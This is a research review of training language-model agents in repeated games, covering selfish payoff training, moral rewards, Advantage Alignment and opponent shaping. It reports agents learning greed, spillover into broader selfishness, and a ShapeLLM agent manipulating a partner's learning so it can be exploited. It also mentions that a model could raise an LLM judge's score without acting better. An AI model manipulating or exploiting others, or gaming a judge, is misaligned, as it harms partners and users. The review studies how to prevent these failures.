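Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same outcome in more models and richer games. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against copies of themselves, using a version of GRPO adapted to multi-round games. Matches lasted ten rounds, and each round of delay reduced a payoff's weight by only 4% or 10%, depending on the game. Later payoffs therefore counted enough for the models to learn to cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner.

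The first game was the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and the options labelled A and B. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth either 1 or 10 points per item to each player, and both players can see all the values. They request quantities at the same time, and if the requests exceed the supply, each player gets a share proportional to its request.

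The third game, Trust-and-Split, has only coins to divide, but it adds private information and messages. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message before the players make their requests.

The table shows the average payoffs per round that follow from the rules. Cooperation means that each item goes to the player who values it more.

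| Game | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Greedy player / cooperator | How the trained agents played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 1 each | 5 / 0 | Defected |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 each | 82.5 each | 141.7 / 68.3 | Asked for the maximum of every item, including those they valued less |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 each | 27.5 each | 52.5 / 25 | Told the truth about their hands, then asked for all the coins |

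Average rewards converged to the greedy payoff for every model in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began above that payoff and fell to it during training. In the other two games, only the Qwen models rose above it, and only briefly, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. The evidence that training removes cooperation a model already had therefore comes mainly from the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest of the three games.

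The result in Trust-and-Split is surprising because players gain so little from greed. When both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five. When a player with the losing hand asks for everything, it gains 5 points and its partner loses 50. Greed would no longer benefit the player if it made the partner just 21 percentage points more likely to be greedy with a losing hand in the next round. Either the models hardly reacted to each other's earlier requests, or the delayed penalty was too small to stand out from the random variation in scores.

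The models could learn the cooperative solution. When Piche and colleagues kept the algorithm but rewarded each agent for the sum of both players' points, Qwen-2.5-7B agents averaged 49.9 points each in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. Agents trained on their own points averaged 27.5. But the shared reward didn't teach the agents to protect themselves. When they played against agents trained on their own points, they got 17.5 points a round and their opponents got 50.6.

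### Selfishness outside the game

Training on one game can also change a model's behaviour on other tasks. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (2025), trained a model to maximise its payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then compared it with the original model on tasks not used in training.

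The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original across three tests. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the division. Social Value Orientation measures how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff when choosing between ways of sharing. The third test was a narcissism questionnaire, which covers both self-admiration and rivalry with others.

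A fairly innocent explanation for the change in the first two tasks is that both involve dividing something of value, and the model may have learned to treat any such task as a contest for points. This explains the questionnaire results less well, since the questionnaire has no payoffs to maximise. But a model's answers about itself are weak evidence of how it would act, and a comparison with the original model can't separate the effect of learning to exploit from other effects of the training. A better comparison would be a second model trained for just as long against a partner that retaliates.

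Spillover can also be beneficial. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of tests, including some outside the training domains. A developer that trains a purchasing agent on profits therefore has reason to check how the agent treats its users as well as its suppliers.

### Partners that make cooperation pay

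Naive training has produced cooperation when the partner was fixed and reciprocated. Piche and colleagues first used the corrected algorithm to train agents that play roughly tit-for-tat, then froze them and trained new agents against them on ordinary payoffs. The new agents learned to cooperate. But a new agent trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, began exploiting it after about 50 training steps, and its advantage kept growing. Both learners started from the same Qwen model and maximised only their own reward, so the difference in what they learned came from how their partners responded.

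An agent can learn to cooperate with a reciprocator without learning to reciprocate. Against tit-for-tat at payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always cooperates earns the maximum possible, so learning to punish defection would not raise its payoff. A defector could easily exploit an agent trained only with such partners. To learn retaliation from payoffs, the agent would also have to play partners against which unconditional cooperation loses points.

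Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used a much more varied set of partners. Their agents were small networks trained only on this kind of game, and each match lasted 100 rounds. Agents played half their matches against another learner and half against fixed memory-one strategies, with the five probabilities drawn at random each time. They could tell which kind of partner they had only from its moves. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both a standard policy-gradient method and a new one that the researchers had designed.

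Removing either feature of this design, by training the agents only against another learner or by telling them who their partner was, led to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues explain this in steps, which they tested separately. Playing against the random strategies teaches an agent to work out during a match how its partner behaves and to settle on the best reply. Another learner can then extort it by making cooperation the best reply while taking the larger share of the gains. When two agents trained as extortionists played each other and kept learning, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. An agent that knows it is facing another learner doesn't need to work anything out, so its partner has nothing to influence during the match.

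The resulting cooperation is conditional. An agent that finds the best reply to each partner will cooperate when defecting would lose it points later, and it will exploit a partner that never retaliates.

Weis and colleagues expect their method to work for large language models, which already adapt to the history in a prompt. But an ablation by Piche and colleagues shows that varied opponents alone don't guarantee this. Qwen agents played about half their matches against older versions of themselves, and without the corrected algorithm all three runs in each game still ended in greedy play. Those older versions also came from naive training, though, and probably offered far less variety than randomly drawn strategies, some of which reward cooperation and punish defection.

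## Reciprocity trained with moral rewards

A developer who wants reciprocity can change what the training rewards. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues kept the set-up in which payoffs alone had produced a defector, but added moral rewards to the payoffs or used them instead. They based these rewards on deontological ethics and utilitarianism. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it follows a norm, which here was not to defect against a partner that had just cooperated. Utilitarianism judges an action by the good it does for everyone, which in this game means both players' points.

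### Three rewards, one round at a time

The payoffs T, R, P and S were 4, 3, 1 and 0. The first moral reward was −3 if the agent defected when its partner had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The second was the sum of both players' payoffs. The third was the agent's own payoff plus the first reward.

The table shows which move earns more reward, and by how much, for an agent that considers only the current round. The agent here probably did so, since later rounds seem to have carried no weight in this training.

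| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defect, by 1 | Defect, by 1 | Always defect |
| Penalty alone | Cooperate, by 3 | Tie | Any that always returns cooperation |
| Sum of payoffs | Cooperate, by 2 | Cooperate, by 2 | Always cooperate |
| Own payoff and penalty | Cooperate, by 2 | Defect, by 1 | Tit-for-tat |

At these payoffs, defecting always earns the agent 1 extra point. With the combined reward, defecting after the partner has cooperated also brings a penalty larger than that point, so the agent earns more by cooperating. There is no penalty after the partner has defected, so the agent then earns more by defecting.

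The two players' payoffs sum to 6 when both cooperate, 4 when one does and 2 when neither does. An agent's cooperation therefore always adds 2 to the sum, even if the partner keeps defecting. A partner gains one point per round by defecting against an agent that keeps cooperating.

The penalty alone doesn't determine how an agent responds to a defection. Tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, Forgiver and always cooperate never incur the penalty. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift do, because both keep defecting after DC, when the partner has just cooperated.

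The combined reward produces tit-for-tat only if the penalty exceeds the gain from defecting. A penalty of 3 is enough with the standard payoffs, where defecting gains at most 2 points. In the game that Pal and colleagues used, defecting gains 9 points, so an agent trained with this reward would always defect. Multiplying Tennant and colleagues' payoffs by ten would have the same effect, although it wouldn't change the game strategically.

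The result also depends on training giving little weight to future rounds. If training gave the next round more than a third of its full weight, cooperating with tit-for-tat would be the best choice in every situation, as with plain payoffs, so the agent would not learn to retaliate.

### What the agents learned

Tennant and colleagues trained each agent for 1,000 episodes of five rounds against tit-for-tat, and repeated every run five times. Training on the summed payoffs produced mutual cooperation. In later tests the agent cooperated almost every time, whatever its partner had just done, as the one-round analysis predicts. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been unable to take the partner's last move into account, though the reward also gave it no incentive to do so.

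The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on summed payoffs had the same weakness, and lost heavily to greedy opponents even though their training counted later rounds. Counting later rounds can make punishment worthwhile under this reward, but only if the agent meets defectors that respond to punishment, and these agents trained with other cooperators. Sharing a reward doesn't reliably make agents more cooperative in other settings either. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents on one collective reward for completing tasks in *Avalon-M1*. They found that cooperation in separate collective-action games depended on incentives and enforcement and did not improve uniformly.

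The agent trained on the penalty alone soon stopped defecting against cooperators almost entirely. It also cooperated more in general, although the reward did not encourage this. One plausible reason is that the prompts after an opponent cooperates and after it defects differ by only a few words, so training that makes cooperation more likely after one will tend to do the same after the other unless a reward counteracts this.

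The agent trained with the combined reward behaved as tit-for-tat should in this setup. It avoided defecting against a cooperator, but otherwise cooperated and defected about equally often across the five runs. Each episode began with a randomly chosen previous round, and two tit-for-tat players keep copying each other from there. They both cooperate throughout if that round was mutual cooperation, both defect throughout if it was mutual defection, and otherwise take turns defecting. If the four possible starting rounds are equally likely, a tit-for-tat agent cooperates in half of the rounds.

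Even a little forgiveness would have been visible in the cooperation rates. An agent that always returned cooperation and forgave one defection in five would have cooperated in 66% of rounds over these short episodes. The paper describes the rates only approximately, so this is a rough check, but it suggests the combined reward taught something close to strict tit-for-tat.

By the same reasoning, the agent trained on the penalty alone must have sometimes cooperated after a defection during training, because it cooperated more against the same partner. But when it later played a random partner, with new names for the options, it mostly defected after a defection. This inconsistency is unsurprising, because both moves earn the same reward after a defection.

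When two agents learned at the same time, the penalty alone worked about as well as before, while the other two moral rewards led to slightly more defection. With the summed payoffs, the game itself can't explain the extra defection, since cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the partner does. Noisier training is a more likely cause.

### Retraining a selfish agent

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral rewards could undo selfish training. They trained agents on their own payoffs for 500 episodes, then for another 500 on either the penalty alone or the summed payoffs. They call this "unlearning", by which they mean changing the agent's priorities, not erasing knowledge.

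Both moral rewards made the selfish agents more cooperative, including when two agents learned together. They cooperated less than agents trained with moral rewards from the start, but those agents had twice as many episodes of moral training. At test time, the retrained agents played much like agents that had never been selfish.

Once a selfish agent always defects, its tit-for-tat partner defects too, so the agent can't break the norm against defecting on a partner that has cooperated. The random opening rounds prevented this problem by making the partner's last move a cooperation about half the time in the first two rounds of each episode. The penalty would therefore still have applied in roughly one round in five. With the utilitarian reward, which summed the payoffs, the agent had to try cooperating before it could learn that this raised the total. The reward varied widely in that run,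 which the researchers attribute to slower learning under the utilitarian reward.

The penalty alone doesn't affect how an agent responds to defection, so the result of training with it should depend on the agent's earlier training. A selfish agent that learns only to stop defecting against cooperators will keep retaliating against defectors, and so will play tit-for-tat. An agent that always cooperates would not change, and would keep cooperating even with defectors.

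Another test fits this prediction. The researchers told the agents what the partner had played last time, without showing any payoffs, and counted how often they copied it. Agents trained only on the penalty tended to copy cooperation, and those first trained selfishly tended to copy defection. However, the prompt didn't identify which option was cooperative, so an agent that simply preferred one label over the other would have produced the same result, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

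### Learning from calculated answers

Supervised fine-tuning can train a moral rule without trial and error. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, calculated the best choices under two explicit utility functions and trained GPT-4o to imitate them. They used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The players meet only once, so returning cooperation brings no later gains.

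The utility of a strategy is (1 − κ)A + κB, where A is the agent's expected payoff against the opponents it expects to meet and B is its payoff if its opponent followed the same strategy. The "rational" agent has κ = 0, so only A counts. The "moral" agent has κ = 0.5, which gives equal weight to A and to B, the term that reflects Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted this way. Both agents assume that 33% of opponents open with cooperation, 28% cooperate after cooperation and 11% cooperate after a defection, as people did in an earlier experiment.

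At the standard payoffs, a second player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator. It expects to face a cooperator 33% of the time, so defecting adds 0.66 to its expected payoff. But if everyone did this, a player who played one game in each role would earn a total of 5 points instead of 6. The loss of 1 point outweighs the gain of 0.66, so the moral agent returns the cooperation.

If everyone opens with cooperation, nobody has to respond to a defection, so B doesn't depend on how an agent would respond. The moral agent's own payoff then determines how it treats defectors, and it retaliates. The moral term still determines how it treats cooperators, so the agent reaches tit-for-tat in much the same way as one trained on the combined reward.

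Lu and colleagues trained each agent on 400 examples, with payoffs that varied and the calculation written out. They chose most of the examples so that the right answer would differ from the choice of an agent with another motive, such as altruism. The table gives the average share of cooperative choices across six sets of payoffs.

| Player | Opens with cooperation | Returns cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
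|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Rational agent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral agent | 98% | 89% | 6% |

GPT-4o already reciprocated strongly before the moral training, which mainly made the model respond to payoffs. In five of the six payoff sets, the moral agent always returned cooperation and never cooperated after a defection. In the remaining set (90, 45, 15 and 10), it returned cooperation only 32% of the time and cooperated after a defection 38% of the time, while untrained GPT-4o returned cooperation 90% of the time.

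Those odd-looking answers follow fairly closely from the formula. In that game, two cooperators together earn 90 points, less than the 100 that a defector and a cooperator earn. With the beliefs used in training, two strategies are almost exactly tied for best. One opens with cooperation but defects against a cooperator, and the other opens with defection but cooperates with a defector.

The rational agent learned its formula less well. It always opened by cooperating, although its own stated beliefs implied that defecting would earn more. Because it never returned cooperation, the first player would lose out whenever two copies met. Lu and colleagues suspect that too many of their examples had cooperation as the correct opening move. An agent trained by imitation can pick up this pattern without doing the calculation.

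Results from a repeated pricing game raise a similar doubt about the moral agent. It charged less than the other agents, and less than the competitive level when the prompt stressed competition. But two sellers would charge more if each based its price on what would happen if both charged the same, because B is highest at the monopoly price. The model may have learned a looser idea of moral conduct that takes buyers into account.

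GPT-4o remained highly cooperative under both the "rational" and the "moral" prompt, and it responded little to the payoffs. Describing the preferences in a prompt was therefore not an adequate substitute for training.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the move

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, object that training of this kind stays within games and ignores the reasoning behind a choice. The second objection applies more to Tennant and colleagues' work, where agents answered with only a move, than to Lu and colleagues' work, which included written calculations. An and Du used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on moral dilemmas, rewarding both the decision and reasoning in the style of a chosen ethical framework. The model's answers to unseen dilemmas moved substantially towards the utilitarian or deontological ones. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the answers treated as correct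 for each framework, so the result shows agreement with that model's interpretation. None of the dilemmas involved a partner who could return a favour.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, September 2026) again applied this idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One group of agents received their payoffs plus a reward for moral actions, as in Tennant and colleagues' combined reward. Another group received their payoffs plus a score for moral reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the reasoning from 0 to 4, based partly on whether it supported the chosen move.

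The experiment shows little about how either reward teaches reciprocity. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training. In one set of runs, the reward for moral actions applied in only 10 of 3,040 attempts. The partner played tit-for-tat, which rarely defects against such a cooperative agent, so the model also had few chances to learn how to respond to a defection.

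Singh mainly wanted to know whether moral training still works when a prompt tells the model to adopt an amoral persona. Both kinds of moral reward made the largest model much more resistant to most personas, though prompts to play a named fictional character remained hard to resist. A random reward did not have this effect. The trained model also became less accurate on a standard ethics test.

The persona test used short stories with four possible actions, not repeated games, so it can't show whether an agent would keep returning cooperation under the same pressure. Singh also didn't check the scores from the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, against human judgments. A model could raise its score by writing text that the judge rates highly, without necessarily acting better.

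### Following a norm without a strategic reason

An agent trained on the penalty alone returns cooperation because training penalized responding to cooperation with defection. It doesn't need to expect retaliation or see any benefit in cooperating. One objection is that this is mere obedience, and that the agent will keep following the norm when it no longer serves its purpose.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes that human norms remain stable because people sanction violations, and that seeing others do so makes people more likely to comply with the norm and enforce it. Tennant and colleagues' penalty ends with training, so nothing afterward punishes an agent for breaking the norm, and an agent trained only on the penalty has learned no reason to punish others. A group of such agents might cooperate well among themselves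 but do nothing about a defector that joined them.

But people also follow norms that don't benefit them. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) defines norm internalization as a tendency to do what most of the community does, even when that leaves one worse off. An agent can also stop having a strategic reason to cooperate, as when GPT-5.2 cooperated with a generous partner for 19 rounds and defected in the last. An agent that follows Tennant and colleagues' norm would cooperate in that round and lose only 1 point under their payoffs.

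An agent can follow the norm without being easy to exploit. If it also retaliates against every defection, it plays tit-for-tat, and a partner gains nothing by defecting in a long match. The agents trained on summed payoffs are far easier to exploit because they cooperate whatever the partner has done.

According to Tennant and colleagues, the norm has the practical advantage of requiring less information. To reward an agent for the sum of payoffs, a developer has to know or estimate what the partner earned in every round, while the penalty requires only the partner's previous move. For example, a company training a purchasing agent seldom knows its suppliers' profits, but it knows whether they delivered on time.

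That advantage is real but limited. The rules of the prisoner's dilemma define defection, but in other settings someone has to decide which actions count as defection. A late delivery, for example, might be due to bad faith or to a storm. The advantage also applies mainly during training, since a trained agent doesn't need to calculate the reward.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) suggests a compromise based on how people manage norms. Reasoning about a norm's purpose every time takes effort, so an agent could follow learned rules in familiar situations and adjust them in new ones. Lu and colleagues' moral agent does something like this when it stops returning cooperation in a game where mutual cooperation no longer gives the highest total payoff. But it learned to do so from examples that stated both players' payoffs, which an agent following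 the simpler norm doesn't need to know.

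## Training that takes the partner's reactions into account

Payoff training leads two learners to defect partly because neither agent's update accounts for how its play changes what the other learns. Opponent shaping adds that effect to the update. The idea goes back to LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner, with weights θ₂, is about to take a learning step of size η to raise its own score J₂. The agent then adjusts its weights θ₁ to raise J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∂J₂/∂θ₂), its score after that step. The partner's step depends on θ₁, so the agent gets credit for play that makes the partner learn to cooperate. Small LOLA networks arrived at tit-for-tat on their own, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as a spontaneous rediscovery.

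LOLA is impractical for language models because the agent has to know the partner's learning rule, and because the extra term needs second derivatives, which make the amount of computation grow with the square of the number of weights. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that needs less computation, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks.

### How Advantage Alignment credits a move

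A player's advantage in a round is how much better the round turned out for that player than expected. It equals Q − V, where V is the player's expected score from this round onwards before either player moves, and Q is the same expectation given the moves both players made.

Call the agent's advantage in round t Aₜ and the partner's Bₜ. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes the agent's move more or less likely in proportion to Aₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces Aₜ with

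Aₜ + wₜBₜ, where wₜ = βγ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + γ³Aₜ₋₃ + …).

The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so recent rounds count most, and β sets the strength of the added term. Training favours moves that help the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected (wₜ is positive) and moves that hurt the partner when it has done worse (wₜ is negative).

The rule rests on the assumption that the partner makes a move more often the more that move earns it over the rest of the match. If the partner's move in round two helps the agent, and the agent helps the partner in round three, the earlier move becomes more valuable to the partner, which then has reason to make it more often. Likewise, hurting the partner after a harmful move makes that move less valuable to it.

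### Three rounds worked by hand

Suppose two agents start training by cooperating half of the time, regardless of earlier moves. Each expects an average of 2.25 points a round at the standard payoffs, or 0.45 once the payoffs are divided by 5, as Piche and colleagues do in this game. An agent's advantage is then 0.15 after mutual cooperation (0.60 − 0.45), −0.45 when its partner exploits it, and 0.55 when it exploits its partner.

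The table compares two histories in which the partner cooperates in round three. Both use the researchers' settings for this game (β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9).

| | Partner exploited the agent in rounds 1 and 2 | Both cooperated in rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's advantages in rounds 1 and 2 | −0.45, −0.45 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| Discounted sum (0.81A₁ + 0.9A₂) | −0.77 | 0.26 |
| Weight on the partner's advantage, w₃ | −0.35 | 0.12 |
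| Credit for cooperating in round 3 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Credit for defecting in round 3 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Defecting in round three gives the agent an advantage of 0.55 and the partner one of −0.45. After the two bad rounds, the partner's loss raises the credit for defecting to 0.55 + (−0.35)(−0.45), or 0.71. After two rounds of mutual cooperation, the partner's loss reduces the credit to 0.50.

Defecting still earns more credit than cooperating after either history, because a partner that plays at random never repays cooperation. But the margin is 0.61 after the partner has exploited the agent and only 0.33 after it has cooperated, so training lowers the agent's cooperation faster after exploitation. In self-play the partner learns the same thing, so each agent comes to cooperate more often after cooperation than after defection. Once that difference is large enough, cooperating raises the agent's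 own score, and the ordinary term Aₜ favours it too.

The added term multiplies one advantage by another, so doubling all the payoffs would quadruple the term but only double Aₜ, even though the game would be strategically the same. The researchers therefore had to rescale payoffs and choose β separately for each game (0.5, 1 and 2). If β is too high, an agent can collect credit by doing badly itself and then hurting its partner, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. The researchers saw this happen, and chose the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greedy play.

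### Changes for language models

Estimating an advantage requires a baseline. GRPO normally computes one from several sampled answers to the same prompt, but in a ten-round game the prompt contains all the earlier rounds, and sampling new continuations from every round would take too much computation. Piche and colleagues instead play several complete games with the same random draws, such as the values of the items. They compare an agent's score from a given round onwards with the average from that round onwards in the other games of the group. This removes the effect of the random draws without training a second network to predict scores.

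They also changed the opponents so that, in about half of the games, the agent plays an earlier version of itself and can't specialise in beating the latest one. Storing these versions takes little space because training changes only a small add-on to the model.

Training requires both players' payoffs, because the formula uses the partner's advantage. These are easy to obtain when an agent trains against copies of itself, but a company dealing with real suppliers seldom knows their profits. Once trained, the agent does not need this information and plays from the same prompt as any other player.

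### Results in three games

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct eight times on each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a script that always cooperates. Against a script that always defects, they cooperated in the first round and then defected. Over ten rounds, the defector therefore earns 14 points, or 1.4 a round, when it could have earned 3 a round by cooperating.

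The table gives average points per round in the two richer games, with the agent's score first. Greedy partners ask for everything. The cooperators in Split No-Comm follow a script, and those in Trust-and-Split are agents trained on the sum of both players' points.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent with its copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Trained agent with a cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
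| Trained agent with a greedy partner | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Cooperator with a greedy partner | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |

A partner earns more by cooperating with the trained agent than by being greedy, by about 16 points a round in Split No-Comm and 7 in Trust-and-Split. Against an unconditional cooperator, the partner earns more by being greedy. In Split No-Comm, greed then earns 141.7 points and cooperation earns 127.5.

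### Runs that turned greedy

These averages combine successful and failed runs. In each of the two richer games, two of the eight runs ended at the average score of persistently greedy agents, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. If the two failed runs played just like the greedy agents, the other six averaged about 119 points in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split when playing copies of themselves, both about 93% of the maximum.

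The failed runs also account for some of the exploitation of cooperators. By the same estimate, the six successful agents in Trust-and-Split and their cooperative partners earned about 43 points each, so the unequal averages in the table come almost entirely from the two failed runs. In Split No-Comm, the successful agents still earned more than their partners, about 131 points to 114. This is unsurprising because an agent that earns points by asking for more has little reason to stop if its partner never retaliates.

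The poor runs had at least partly technical causes. The probabilities the model used to generate text drifted away from those the training program calculated, so the updates became unreliable, and the model increasingly ignored the required answer format. A developer could test the runs and discard the poor ones, but would have to allow computing time for the failures. One run of Trust-and-Split takes about 48 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

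Training failed completely on another model family. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct three times on Trust-and-Split, with the prompt and settings they had used for Qwen. After roughly 400 steps its choices became much more random, and soon afterwards its answers were malformed. Settings chosen for Olmo might have worked, but all the successful results come from Qwen 2.5.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the published prisoner's dilemma result of the original method for small networks, but none of their six runs succeeded. The original paper doesn't give its payoffs, and its released code was written for other games, so they rebuilt the method and tried two sets of payoffs. A missing detail could explain the failure. Even so, a method this sensitive to its settings is harder to rely on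 than the average scores suggest.

### What each part contributes

Piche and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained each reduced version three times. The table gives average points per round in self-play.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
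| Without the grouped baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the added term matters in all three games. Including earlier opponents made a large difference in Split No-Comm, where all three runs without them ended in greedy play. About a quarter of full-method runs also fail there, but at that rate, all three runs would fail by chance only about once in 64 tries. In Trust-and-Split, the agents did just as well without earlier opponents.

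The grouped baseline has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma because that game has no random draws to hold fixed. It matters most in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free messages make scores vary widely. Without it, the agents hardly improved on the untrained model.

### A learner that searches for weaknesses

An agent can do well against fixed scripts and still have a weakness that an opponent trained against it would find. The new agents that Piche and colleagues trained against the frozen agents never outscored them, but similar new agents learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B.

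This is better evidence of resistance to exploitation than a match against a constant defector, since the newcomer could try anything the game allowed. But it doesn't rule out an exploit, because the newcomers all started from the same small model and used one learning method, and the researchers offer no worst-case guarantee.

### A prompt in place of training

If the trained agent plays roughly tit-for-tat, a developer might get the same behaviour by prompting for it. Piche and colleagues tested this with the untrained Qwen model. In the prisoner's dilemma, they prompted the model to play A in the first round and then copy the other agent's previous move, and repeated that this was crucial.

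The prompts for the other two games had to define cooperation and defection. In Split No-Comm, cooperating meant asking for all of an item that the agent values more, none of an item that the partner values more, and half of an item that both value equally. Defecting meant asking for everything. In Trust-and-Split, cooperating meant telling the truth about one's hand and leaving the coins to the player with the winning hand. Defecting meant lying about the hand and asking for all ten coins. Both prompts told the model to cooperate first, then respond to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection.

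The prompted model played much like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In the two more complex games, it did not combine cooperation with resistance to greed as well as the trained agent did.

The rules are not the main problem, because two agents that followed them perfectly would earn 127.5 points each in Split No-Comm and 50 each in Trust-and-Split, more than the trained agents earned with their copies. In Split No-Comm, a perfect follower would also do almost as well as a greedy partner. It would lose the first round and then ask for everything, averaging 81.1 points to the partner's 88.4, which is close to the trained agent's result.

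The prompted model evidently struggled to apply the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma it only had to copy a letter, but in Split No-Comm it had to compare two players' values for three items and work out whether the partner's last request had been fair given the previous round's values. The game's instructions, meanwhile, called for only the proposal. Mistakes also spread under tit-for-tat, because if one agent misjudges a round and asks for too much, its copy retaliates in the next.

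### Would a stronger model or a better prompt close the gap?

For Split No-Comm, a stronger model probably would. The comparisons are simple for a recent frontier model, and a developer could also have a short program calculate the fair request and have the model submit it.

In Trust-and-Split, the prompt has a flaw that would remain even if the agent followed the prompt better. A greedy partner with the winning hand tells the truth and asks for all the coins, as a cooperator would. It reveals its greed only when it holds the losing hand. An agent that judges the partner by the last round alone would therefore forgive a truthful but greedy partner about half the time. Under the game's payoffs, that partner would average about 41 points a round over ten rounds, compared with the 30.0 that greedy agents earned against the trained agent.

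A better prompt would tell the agent to judge its partner by the most recent round in which the partner held the losing hand. That would cut the greedy partner's average to about 32 points. The prompt could also specify how to treat a request that is only slightly too large, which the original leaves open, and could allow for occasional mistakes.

A larger model may not do better when it has to find its own strategy. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models in a hider-seeker game against an opponent that models how another agent learns. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored −13.0 and −16.1. Higher reasoning effort did not consistently improve scores either. Asking the model to estimate the opponent's strategy before each move helped GPT-5.4 as hider but hurt Qwen 2.5 against an opponent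 that played win-stay, lose-shift. However, these models had to outguess an opponent, which is harder than following a written rule.

The comparison shows only that training gave a small model a skill that instructions alone did not, in games where a person could still write down the right rule. Training's advantage might last longer where nobody can say in advance what counts as defection, because Advantage Alignment works from payoffs and needs no such definition. Piche and colleagues didn't test a frontier model with a tit-for-tat prompt or train a new learner to exploit the prompted agent.

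### Shaping a partner into being exploited

Accounting for a partner's learning doesn't necessarily produce reciprocity. In ShapeLLM, a method Garcia Segura and colleagues introduced in 2025, one agent, the shaper, learns to influence how its partner learns. The naive partner updates its weights after every 20-round match. The shaper updates only after five such matches, using its total score across them, so it is rewarded for early moves that make the partner easier to exploit later. Its prompt shows the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome.

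The table gives average points per round after training. In chicken, each player prefers to go straight while the other swerves, and both do badly if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, players earn the most if both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
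| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with an extra reward for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The highest payoff in this version of the prisoner's dilemma is 4, so the shaper was defecting almost all the time against a partner that kept cooperating. The partner earned far less than the 1 point it could have earned by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, and then held its cooperation steady long enough to keep the partner cooperating. It then gradually reduced its cooperation to almost nothing. One plausible reason the partner didn't recover is that it had almost stopped trying defection, so it had little chance to learn during training that defecting would earn more.

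The result held when Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper averaged at least 3.95 points against each. All the agents used the same small Gemma model, and larger models may be harder to shape.

Shaping produced cooperation when cooperation gave the shaper its highest reward. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, but every pair with a shaper settled on stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers had to raise the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation above its reward for exploiting the partner. Rewarding it for the sum of both players' points would not have been enough, because they found that this favoured the shaper cooperating while its partner defected.

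### Why the training partner matters

Advantage Alignment and ShapeLLM both take the partner's reactions into account, but Advantage Alignment produced agents that reciprocate, while ShapeLLM produced an agent that exploits its partner. A likely reason is that the Advantage Alignment agents trained with copies that were also learning to punish bad treatment, while the ShapeLLM agent trained only with a naive learner that never punished it effectively.

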